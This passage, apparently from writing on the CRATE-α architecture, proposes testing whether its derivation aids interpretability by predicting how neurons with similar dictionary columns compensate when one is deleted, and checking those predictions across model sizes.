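A derivation might still help people predict a model's behaviour in ways that other designs don't allow. In CRATE-α's block, neurons with similar dictionary columns suppress one another, so deleting one should let the others take over part of its role. A researcher could use the dictionary to predict which neurons will do this and how much the model's answer will change. Comparing those predictions with the actual changes at several model sizes would test whether the derivation helps people understand what a trained model does.
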